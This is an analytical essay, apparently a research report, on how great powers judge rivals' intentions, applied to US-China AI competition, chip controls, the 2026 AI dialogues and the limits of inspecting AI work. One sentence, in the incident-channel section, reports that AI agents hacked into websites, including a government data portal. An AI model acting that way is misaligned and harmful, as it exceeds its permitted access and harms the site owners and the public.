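In *Is War Rational?*, a conference paper from the early 2000s, Lindley looked for a book on how much misperception there is and concluded that none existed. There still seems to be no representative count of correct and incorrect readings of great powers' intentions, and the best-known surveys measured other things.

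Ernest May's *Knowing One's Enemies* (1984) is a collection of essays on how governments assessed their rivals before the two world wars, so all of its cases come from periods that ended in catastrophe. The essays cover armed forces as well as aims, and they report both overestimates and underestimates. Rasor notes in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* that the British underestimated both the Japanese and Germany's forces but exaggerated the danger from the German air force.

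In his conclusion, May separates a rival's capabilities from its "proclivities", meaning what it is inclined to do, but later scholars summarise his finding in opposite ways. Jervis reports that May thought governments before 1914 judged intentions better than capabilities. Charlie Hall, reviewing *The Image of the Enemy* (Maddrell, 2015), a sequel to May's book, says May thought intelligence agencies usually understand capabilities better. Both summaries could be right if the pattern changed between the wars. Jervis thinks governments before 1939 misjudged capabilities less badly than their predecessors had, but misjudged intentions even more. If he is right, neither capabilities nor intentions are always easier to judge.

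The sequel has eight chapters on rivalries and conflicts since 1945, chosen for variety rather than to be representative. Its most useful finding for this question is that errors can reinforce themselves. Raymond Garthoff's chapter argues that Soviet leaders' hostility to the United States put pressure on the KGB to send them reports that supported it, and that these reports then deepened the hostility. Personal contact with American leaders did more to reduce it than intelligence did. Another chapter describes how American agencies treated most terrorism as a minor threat before September 2001 and exaggerated the threat afterwards.

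*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) sorts errors by type and traces how each could lead to war, but does not count them. A government may misjudge the capabilities or intentions of its adversary or of a third state. Misjudging a third state matters because two rivals can understand each other well and still blunder into a larger war, as Germany did when it misjudged what Britain would do in Germany's quarrel with France and Russia. Some errors lead to war through arms races and spirals, and others through a failure to prepare or to deter. A single count of misperceptions would therefore combine errors that call for opposite remedies.

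Yarhi-Milo chose her three cases so that the rival's military power and costly actions varied, and she recorded which signs each observer relied on. Besides Nazi Germany and Gorbachev's Soviet Union, she studied Jimmy Carter's presidency, when the signs of Soviet intentions conflicted. In June 1979 Moscow signed the SALT II treaty, which called for each side to cut its long-range nuclear missiles and bombers to 2,250. But Moscow also intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, and in December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan.

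Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was quick to see hostile intentions in these interventions. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic, and he did not change his mind even after the invasion of Afghanistan, though Carter changed his drastically. Soviet records released since then suggest that the Politburo was mainly afraid of losing a friendly government on its border, which fits Vance's view better than Brzezinski's. But Yarhi-Milo did not grade any of their judgments, so her three cases cannot be counted as three results in a tally of accuracy.

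She also found circular reasoning in the American intelligence estimates. Analysts made assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces as evidence of Soviet intentions. An agency that expected aggression could therefore confirm that expectation without learning anything new.

Edelstein's *Managing Uncertainty* (2002) asks how established powers deal with rising powers whose intentions are uncertain. His later book, *Over the Horizon*, covers the rise of both Germany and the United States, so his cases are not limited to rises that ended in war. But he mainly explains what governments did about their uncertainty, not how often they judged intentions correctly.

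### Rosato's hard cases

*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) makes the boldest general claim, that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. Rosato points to secrecy and changes of mind, but he also stresses that governments have reasons to mislead. Even a peaceful government may pretend to be aggressive to deter attackers, so threats are ambiguous too.

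Rosato goes too far when he writes, in his brief for International Security, that all states conceal their interests and plans until they are ready to act. Bülow announced in 1897 that Germany wanted a "place in the sun", years before its fleet was ready. Hitler published his ambitions before he came to power. Governments often have to tell their own people what they want, and foreigners can listen. Rosato's argument that intentions may change in the future is harder to answer, as Churchill's mistake about Japan shows.

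Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen challenged Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), and he replied there. In their other work, each of the four defends a source of information that Rosato distrusts. Glaser thinks states can learn something about whether a rival wants more than security. Kydd relies on costly signals. Haas looks at the rival's ideology and institutions. Owen argued in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (1994) that liberals trust states they recognise as liberal, and used the Anglo-American quarrel over Venezuela as one of his cases.

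Rosato's brief has an objection to each:

- **Motives.** They do not settle intentions, since a state may seek security by force.
- **Arms cuts and defensive weapons.** Great powers rarely disarm much, because doing so would leave them exposed. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive.
- **Shared ideology.** Nationalism is stronger. Rosato counts Germany in 1914 as a liberal power, and it fought four others.
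- **Democracy.** Leaders can use their authority and their control of information to get round a peaceful public.
- **International institutions.** Rosato says that bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations do not require members to renounce force explicitly or allow penalties against those that break the rules.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Many historians would not call the Kaiser's Germany liberal, since its chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament. The UN Charter does forbid the threat or use of force, although Rosato could reply that the great powers can veto any penalty. Great powers seldom make deep arms cuts, but that is partly why Gorbachev's 1988 cut was informative.

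Rosato's objections show that each source of information can mislead, but not that all of them together are worthless. A doctor with five unreliable tests can still become more confident of a diagnosis when all five agree, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason. By the summer of 1988, Reagan and Shultz had several imperfect signs that agreed, and these led them to the right conclusion. Weinberger had the same signs and did not change his mind, so they were informative but not compelling.

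In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato chose cases that should have been difficult for his argument. He examined five pairs of great powers that other scholars describe as trusting each other: Germany and Russia from 1871 to 1890, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, France and Germany from 1919 to 1930, Japan and the United States over the same years, and the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. He found acute uncertainty about intentions in all five. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, writes that some of the pairs went through crises that threatened war.

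This is a sensible way to choose cases, because if confidence was missing where scholars most expected to find it, it was probably rare elsewhere. But the result depends on what counts as uncertainty. A cautious minister will always write that a rival's future is unclear, and general staffs draw up plans for wars they do not expect. If any such document counts as evidence of uncertainty, no pair of states could qualify as confident in each other. Rosato also left out some easier candidates for trust, such as Britain and France since 1945. He could reply that they were no longer great powers, or that they shared an American protector and a Soviet enemy. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow his claim.

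### From "not certain" to "must compete"

Rosato concludes that great powers will compete for security because they cannot be confident of each other's intentions. Uncertainty alone does not support this conclusion. A government that is not sure its rival is peaceful is not sure the rival is hostile either, and a rival's intentions can become more peaceful as well as more hostile. Soviet leaders who wanted to expand, for example, were eventually succeeded by one who did not. Rosato's conclusion also requires that trusting an enemy do much more damage than distrusting a friend.

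That difference is real, but governments can also choose a policy between relaxing and all-out competition, such as hedging by keeping some forces and allies in reserve. Suppose, with invented figures, that relaxing brings no loss if the rival is peaceful and a loss of 100 if it is hostile. Hedging brings a loss of 4 either way, plus 30 if the rival is hostile. All-out competition brings a loss of 15 either way, plus 10 if the rival is hostile. The table gives the expected loss from each policy.

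| Chance that the rival is hostile | Relax | Hedge | Compete fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **3** | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| 20% | 20 | **10** | 17 |
| 70% | 70 | 25 | **22** |

Relaxing is best only when the chance of hostility is below about 6%, so Rosato is right that relaxing requires great confidence. But full competition is best only above 55%, and between those figures the government should hedge. If hedging protected the country less well, so that it lost a further 70 rather than 30 to a hostile rival, full competition would be best from 18% upwards. Much of the argument therefore depends on how well hedging works. The calculations also leave out the chance that full competition will make a peaceful rival hostile, which would weaken the case for competing.

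Rosato's own cases contain a good deal of hedging. In 1879 Bismarck allied with Austria-Hungary against Russia, then made agreements with Russia in 1881 and 1887. France signed the Locarno treaty with Germany in 1925 and was building fortifications along the German border by 1930. The American navy accepted limits on its battleships in 1922 but kept planning for a war with Japan. These governments did not fully trust their partners, but it would be odd to describe them as competing with all their strength.

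In two of the cases, one side gave up competing while it was still uncertain of the other's intentions. Irfan reports that Rosato explains this by a lack of resources in both Britain and the Soviet Union. The explanation fits the Soviet Union better than Britain, which still had the world's largest navy in 1901 and was building more ships. Irfan points out that Britain chose to use them against rivals that were nearer and more worrying than the United States. A government that can't be sure of any rival still has to decide which to fear most, and Britain decided partly by distance and partly by what it thought each rival was likely to do. Its degree of confidence about each rival therefore affected its policy, even though it could not be certain.

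Edelstein assumes much the same uncertainty about intentions as Rosato does, but thinks it often leads established powers to put off a confrontation. According to the Takshashila Institution's summary of his argument, *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, these powers turn competitive when the rising power begins to assert itself. So uncertainty can lead to too little competition as well as too much.

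A formal model in *Hedging for Better Bets* suggests that limited competition can even help governments learn about each other's intentions. Suppose an aggressive rising power can seize something worth 50 today, or pretend to be friendly and wait for a later gain. It will pretend if its rival drops its guard and the later gain is worth 100, but not if a limited containment policy reduces that gain to 40. Friendly behaviour under containment is therefore better evidence of friendly intentions. The model partly supports Rosato, because even states with compatible aims compete somewhat when power is shifting. But the declining state can still learn enough from the signals to avoid a preventive war, even when the shift is large.

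Jervis gives similar advice without the mathematics. Since a government cannot remove its uncertainty, it should look for policies that will not fail disastrously if it has guessed wrong. He suggests doing this by combining firmness with credible promises, but admits that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how.

### How studying wars inflates the error rate

The usual examples of misperception come from wars. Van Evera's lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, list the ones scholars commonly cite: Germany before both world wars, Japan and Italy before the second, and Korea. Such a list leaves out correct judgments that kept the peace and mistakes that did no harm.

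Suppose great powers judged each other's intentions 1,000 times, 700 times correctly and 300 times wrongly. War followed 2% of the correct judgments (14 wars) and 10% of the wrong ones (30 wars). A scholar who studied only these 44 wars would find a wrong judgment before 30 of them, or 68%, although only 30% of all the judgments were wrong.

Scholars also can't work backwards from the 68% to find how often governments misread each other overall. If governments had been wrong 600 times in 1,000, and war had followed 34 of the 600 wrong readings and 16 of the 400 correct ones, 68% of the wars would again have involved a misreading. To find the overall rate, somebody would have to study a fair sample of the judgments that weren't followed by war.

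Studies that look only at wars miss misjudgments that did not lead to one. In the late 1870s, Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions during a crisis over the Ottoman Empire, but Britain and Russia did not fight. The historian R. W. Seton-Watson thought that even the most anti-Russian minister in London would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador. Van Evera adds that misperception sometimes prevents war, because a state that doesn't know it is in danger may not start a war it otherwise would have.

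Cases in which an official correctly decided that a neighbour was planning nothing hostile are harder to find. Officials have little reason to write long memoranda about such conclusions, and historians have little reason to look for them. The archives hold many memoranda like Crowe's and Kennan's because both men were writing about trouble.

The existing studies share cases, so adding them up would not solve the problem. Rosato, Yarhi-Milo, Haas and Kydd all use the end of the Cold War. The fourteen judgments in the table come from only five pairs of countries, and some of the judgments influenced others. For example, Chamberlain's concessions helped persuade Hitler that Britain would not fight, so their two mistakes are not independent evidence of how often leaders misjudge intentions.

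Scholars also classify the same case differently. Yarhi-Milo finds that Reagan and Shultz had changed their view of Soviet intentions by mid-1988, while Rosato treats the same years as a time of acute uncertainty. Both accounts could be accurate, since a president can change his mind and still have doubts. A count of correct judgments would need a rule for how much doubt a leader can have before the case no longer qualifies, and the choice of rule would largely determine the result.

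Scholars who turn documents into numbers still have to make such choices. Some have applied content analysis, which involves coding texts and counting what is in them, to the diplomatic papers from the six weeks before the First World War. Jervis objected that their method did not measure perceptions accurately. One quantitative study found that leaders were pessimistic about the coming war, but he thinks they seem, on the whole, to have been optimistic. Grey and Bethmann both made famously gloomy remarks, but it is unclear whether these were their considered opinions.

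### Rational decisions and peaceful transitions

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, in *How States Think* (2023), argue that states are usually rational, meaning that their leaders base decisions on a credible theory of how the world works and reach them through real deliberation. They count Germany's decision for war in 1914 and Japan's in 1941 as rational. Their exceptions include Tirpitz's risk strategy and Britain's reluctance in the late 1930s to commit an army to the continent. Their definition doesn't require a government to be right about its rival, so Japan's leaders could deliberate carefully and still wrongly believe that Roosevelt wanted a war in the Pacific.

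Scholars disagree about rationality almost as much as about aims. Lindley disputes Sagan's view that the debate in Tokyo before Pearl Harbor was rational, because he thinks some options were never really open for discussion.

Other scholars have asked how often the side that starts a war wins it, on the theory that a government that calculates well will pick wars it can win. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that initiators won 42 of 58 wars, or 72%. Lindley found 49 of 79, or 62%, for wars since 1823, but only 25 of 47, or 53%, for those since 1900. An earlier edition of the same data had given him 29 of 66, or 44%. Revising the dataset was therefore enough to move the initiators' win rate from below half to above half, even though it is much easier to record who won a war than whether a government was right about its enemy's intentions. The win rates also don't directly measure how well governments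 judged intentions, because a government may win a war that it started over a false alarm.

Counts of power transitions have the same limitation. Graham Allison, in *Destined for War* (2017), lists sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that twelve ended in war. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, in *Graceful Decline?* (2011), chose their cases by a rule, taking the eighteen occasions since 1870 when a great power fell in the economic rankings and stayed down for several years. They found that the declining power cut back its commitments in eleven to fifteen of them. Decline looks far less dangerous in their study than in Allison's list, largely because they include episodes that people don't remember as contests for supremacy.

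Neither count records what the governments believed about each other. Allison's list classifies Britain's rivalry with Germany as ending in war and its rivalry with the United States as ending in peace. British ministers could have judged the intentions of both rivals equally well, because Selborne and Salisbury gave way to the Americans while worrying about what the United States might become.

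## What the record suggests about American and Chinese aims in AI

American and Chinese officials are in roughly the position Eyre Crowe was in when he wrote about Germany in 1907. They have a long list of things their rival has done, little access to its secret papers, and two explanations that each account for most of the list. The dominance hypothesis is that the rival is deliberately seeking a large enough lead in AI that it could dictate to everyone else. The drift hypothesis is that it wants growth and security and has no such plan, but might seek dominance if a large lead ever made that easy. On the three-step scale, the rival would be expansionist if the dominance hypothesis is correct and opportunistic at most if the drift hypothesis is correct.

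The lead people worry about is usually in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any mental work a person can, or in superintelligence, which would do that work far better.

### The case about the United States

American leaders say openly that they want to lead in AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the best chips for training AI and the equipment for making them. Two administrations that disagreed about most things shared this aim, so it will probably outlast Trump.

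Chinese leaders describe the policy as an attempt to hold their country down. Xi Jinping said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, has warned the Security Council against technological barriers and against defining national security too broadly, according to El Balad's *الصين*.

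According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied on 1 December 2026 that Washington wanted to strangle China or change its regime. But he said it did "insist on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". The denial is weak evidence because he could easily have made it whether or not it was true, and he was speaking days before Trump was due to meet Xi for the fourth time that year. His insistence on a favorable balance doesn't tell us much about American intentions either. Crowe regarded British supremacy at sea as no threat to peaceful neighbours, and Colby seems to see American strength in Asia the same way.

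The commercial focus of American policy gives the drift hypothesis better support. Much of the Action Plan concerns data centres, electricity, research and the sale of American AI systems to friendly countries, and "dominance" often means market share. But the Action Plan also aims to have other countries rely on American systems rather than Chinese ones, and that reliance can become political leverage.

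### The case about China

Americans disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, then a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters in November 2024 that it was, and the commission recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. William Hannas, who studies Chinese science at Georgetown University, argues that Chinese researchers are pursuing AGI by several routes, including imitating the brain. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI the company's destination, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence.

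Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on applying existing AI. That month the Chinese government published its AI Plus policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials also report progress in terms of adoption. According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, the industry ministry official Wei Wei announced that more than 30% of large manufacturers now use AI. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026) reports that another agency has helped 106 industry groups build data sets for training AI.

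But Wei also promised support for advanced chips, brain-inspired AI and "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave. Hannas could cite these promises, while Schmidt and Xu could cite the rest of the announcement.

Their disagreement is weaker evidence of Chinese intentions than it seems. A government may race towards AGI for fear that another country will get there first, and one that prioritizes widespread use of AI may still be seeking power. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading new technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them first. If he is right, AI Plus could make China dominant even if the officials behind it only want more profitable factories.

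### Acts that both kinds of state would take

Most of what the two governments have done would make sense under either hypothesis.

| Act | Why a state seeking dominance would do it | Why a state seeking growth and security would do it | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, from 2022 | To keep China behind | To keep advanced AI out of Chinese weapons | Poorly |
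| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | To organise the effort | To help American firms and please voters | Slightly, towards dominance |
| H200 chip sales, from December 2025 | To make Chinese firms dependent | To earn money and ease tension | Somewhat, towards drift |
| White House accord, September 2026 | To prevent accidents that would slow its laboratories | To prevent accidents | Hardly at all |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | To shape rules that bind others | To avoid living under other people's rules | Hardly at all |
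| AI Plus, from August 2025 | To build the economic base for power | To raise productivity | Poorly |
| Chinese chip self-reliance | To be free to confront America | To survive an embargo | Poorly |
| Chinese rules for AI services | To keep control at home | To keep control at home | Not at all |

The American decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China comes closest to a costly signal. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China the H200, which is one generation behind its best chip, if the American government received 25% of the revenue. A government determined to keep China as weak as possible would probably have refused. But in July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended selling China a weaker chip by saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted to the American technology stack". By that reasoning, a government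 that wanted dominance would also sell chips.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese organisations had been going abroad to rent computing power they could not buy. Washington may have a careful plan to sell older chips and withhold newer ones, or it may be divided. In Germany's case, Crowe thought that inconsistent schemes counted against a master plan.

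On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is weak evidence about whether the United States seeks dominance, because it concerns how American companies behave, and even a country rushing to dominate would want its laboratories under control.

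China released its governance plan three days after the American Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang used the occasion to propose a world organisation for AI cooperation. A country that is behind in AI gains from rules that would bind the country ahead, whatever it intends to do if it catches up. The same is true of technical standards. Chinese officials said their country had led work on 78 international standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes essential chip-making machines, China backed both international rules on military AI and continued talks on export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

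China began pursuing chip self-reliance before the American export controls of 2022. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, and in 2017 it announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls cannot have created either ambition, just as Crowe's memorandum cannot have prompted a fleet that Tirpitz had already designed. But the controls probably made self-reliance more urgent.

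China's domestic AI rules are strict, but they mainly cover services offered to the public. The 2023 rules require safety assessments for public services that could sway opinion, and exempt systems that developers don't release to the public. So they are not evidence that Beijing has a secret AGI project or that it would slow one down.

A more revealing test may come if Chinese models take a clear lead. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies now publish their models so that anyone can download and run them. China gives up little by allowing this while American models are better, and the published models take customers from American firms. If Beijing still let companies publish the best models once China led, that would be good evidence against the dominance hypothesis.

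For now, the public evidence in both countries fits drift slightly better than a settled plan. American policy has changed too much to look like one, and Chinese officials spend much of their effort on factories and devices. The evidence favors drift only slightly because any settled plan would probably be secret.

### A dialogue with two names

The two governments held their first talks on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) and 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* report. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

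The two governments announced the talks under different names. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in" November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title does not limit the talks to AI smarter than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

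They also stressed different subjects. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said time had been short in September and specifics would wait until November. It suggests that the next session should define what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and what happens if one side fails to. Bessent, in remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), said he expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

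It is unclear whether the November session took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by 4 December that the officials had met. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, so some exchange took place within the American deadline.

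Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control and did not mention military decisions. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts. Such a promise does little to show which hypothesis is right, because even a government that planned to dominate the world would not want a machine to start a war.

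### Mirror images, dissenters and the response to pressure

Each government describes its rival's AI policy as a drive for supremacy and its own as protection. The two accounts are similar, but one may be more accurate than the other, as in the telegrams of 1946, when Kennan described Stalin better than Novikov described Truman. The telegrams also show why readers should ask who wanted a text written. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, and Colby's tone has softened as Trump has courted Xi.

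It is more useful to check what each side leaves out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Bessent attributing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China building its own chips. He did not add in those remarks that American controls had given Chinese companies a reason to do so. When Fu complained of technological barriers, he could have mentioned that Beijing had itself banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, before suspending the ban.

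The Manchurian case is a reason to ask who in Washington could order the next restriction and who could stop it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that divisions inside the American administration were driving the new curbs, and that the agencies run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had helped to draft them. Bessent therefore leads the dialogue with China while his department works on the restrictions China most resents. Trump may have meant it when he told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has only about two years left in office.

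Chinese dissent is much harder to see than American dissent. Chinese officials who think that self-reliance wastes money, or that the American threat is exaggerated, have little reason to say so to foreigners, so their silence does not show that Beijing is united. American analysts who want to know how Chinese aims might change could ask which ministries and companies gain from wide use of AI and which gain from a race, as Legro's work on foreign policy doctrines would suggest.

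American officials could also be right that China wants to lead in AI but wrong about how it will react to pressure, as Hornbeck was about Japan. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, which suggests the controls are working. But Chinese companies ordered few H200s when they had the chance, so relaxing a restriction may not undo the effort it encouraged. So far Beijing has mixed threats with conciliation. Its commerce ministry has threatened to retaliate against the November rules, while Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen.

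If Chinese leaders believe, as Japan's did in 1941, that America will answer any concession with another demand, they have no reason to offer anything in return for relief from chip controls. Washington could test this by stating what would lead it to lift a particular control. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, asked American visitors in November for closer AI cooperation and told them China would not become another United States, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Wang could likewise say which American action would change Chinese policy.

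### Rosato's forecast and the reassurance reply

In his 2015 brief for International Security, Rosato predicted that if China kept rising, its competition with the United States would be "virtually inevitable". He did not mention AI, but he listed new technology among the reasons a government might revise its intentions. His argument implies that even if the United States judges China's intentions correctly today, a breakthrough in a Chinese laboratory could change them, and that American intentions could change in the same way. Each government would therefore treat the other's progress as a threat and try to stay ahead, and talks would not stop them.

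The events of 2026 fit part of this forecast. The Commerce Department issued its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi, and neither government has offered to slow its AI work for the other's sake. But Rosato also wrote that the two countries would "go to great lengths" to strengthen their positions in Asia, and a government doing that would not license the sale of powerful chips to its main rival. The two countries' policies so far look more like hedging than full competition.

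In a more hopeful forecast, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2011, Charles Glaser argued that nuclear weapons and the Pacific Ocean make both countries fairly safe, so neither needs to treat every gain by the other as a danger, and that Washington should avoid exaggerating the Chinese threat. His argument applies to AI only as long as AI does not undermine nuclear deterrence, in which case both governments are secure enough to take some risks to reassure each other.

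The incident channel could give them a way to do it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, and asks how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The case is plausible, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A government that promptly reported such an incident would expose its own failure and perhaps its capabilities.

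A government would risk more by reporting an embarrassing incident through the channel than it did by agreeing to set the channel up, so a report would be stronger evidence of its aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks it 50% likely that a rival seeks only growth and security, rather than dominance. If a rival seeking only growth and security would agree to a channel 95% of the time, and one seeking dominance 90% of the time, the agreement raises the observer's estimate to 51%. If the first would promptly report an embarrassing incident 50% of the time, and the second 10% of the time, a single prompt report raises the estimate from 50% to 83%. These figures assume that both governments know what they have promised to report, but Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, points out that they still have to define an "incident".

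Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely, and that Trump feels able to hold these talks because he is confident that America is ahead. If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, the talks may depend on the American lead. They would then be most likely to break down as China caught up, when each government would have the most reason to worry about the other's intentions.

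## Where lessons from territorial rivalry fail for AI

The conduct of a rival's soldiers settled two long arguments about its intentions. British ministers agreed about Hitler after German soldiers entered Prague, and Bush stopped doubting Gorbachev after Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks while Eastern Europe's communist governments fell. Anyone could see where those soldiers were, but a government can train a much stronger AI model without moving anything across a border, and its rival may not learn about the model until somebody uses it.

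A border also gives the three-step scale a fixed reference point. A status quo power is content with the land it holds, but a country that only wants to keep its place in AI has to keep building as long as its rivals' models improve. To other countries, this looks much like an attempt to pull ahead. Crowe had the same difficulty when he tried to infer German aims from the size of the German fleet.

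The great powers agreed to limit their battleships in 1922 without inspectors because the ships were easy to count. Each one took years to build, and spies could see it in the shipyard. Governments that cannot observe a rival's AI work from outside would have to ask for access, and the rival may have good reasons to refuse.

### How much inspection a state can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit arms when a deal would save them all money. They think the usual answer, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it. If inspections were good enough, the rival would catch any cheating at once, so it would not need to trust the other state or know whether that state wanted to expand. Even governments that judge intentions badly could then agree to limit arms.

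Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. A visit to check a base for banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

A simplified version of their model, with invented figures, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state that cheats for a year has a 10% chance of getting a new weapon worth 60 to it, and that the effort of trying takes away 1. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. Honouring the deal brings it benefits worth 10, which it loses if the weapon appears or if inspectors discover the attempt first. If inspectors have a chance *d* of discovering an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the cheat loses those benefits with probability 0.1 + 0.9*d*. Its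 expected loss is then 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*), which cancels the expected gain of 5 only if *d* is at least about 44%.

Suppose that any inspection good enough to push *d* above 60% would expose the inspected state to attack. A deal is still possible if *d* is between 44% and 60%. But if cheating becomes a little quicker, with a 15% chance of success each year, *d* has to reach about 76%, and no level of inspection satisfies both governments. A fast-moving technology is therefore harder to limit, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

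The negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s show how governments can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to secret American factories. Negotiators settled on narrower visits and a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

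Iraq shows what can happen when they fail. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and senior American officials concluded that he had weapons to hide. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Some American analysts suggested this explanation at the time, but senior officials still took his obstruction as evidence of guilt.

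If Beijing or Washington refused to let foreigners into a data centre, its rival could easily make the same mistake. A building with no forbidden project in it might still contain military plans, surveillance records or trade secrets.

### Technologies with too many uses

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that two properties of a technology determine how bad this trade-off is. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what it looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it. If they use it in nearly everything they do, close inspection will reveal almost all of their activities.

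They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and found that the record of agreements mostly fits.

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for a deal | Nuclear technology: inspectors must look closely but learn few other secrets |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: inspection is risky, but states need less of it | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: hardly any deals |

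The bottom right corner is called the dead zone. In the late 1970s, for example, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian, but they could not work out how to let the Soviets check this.

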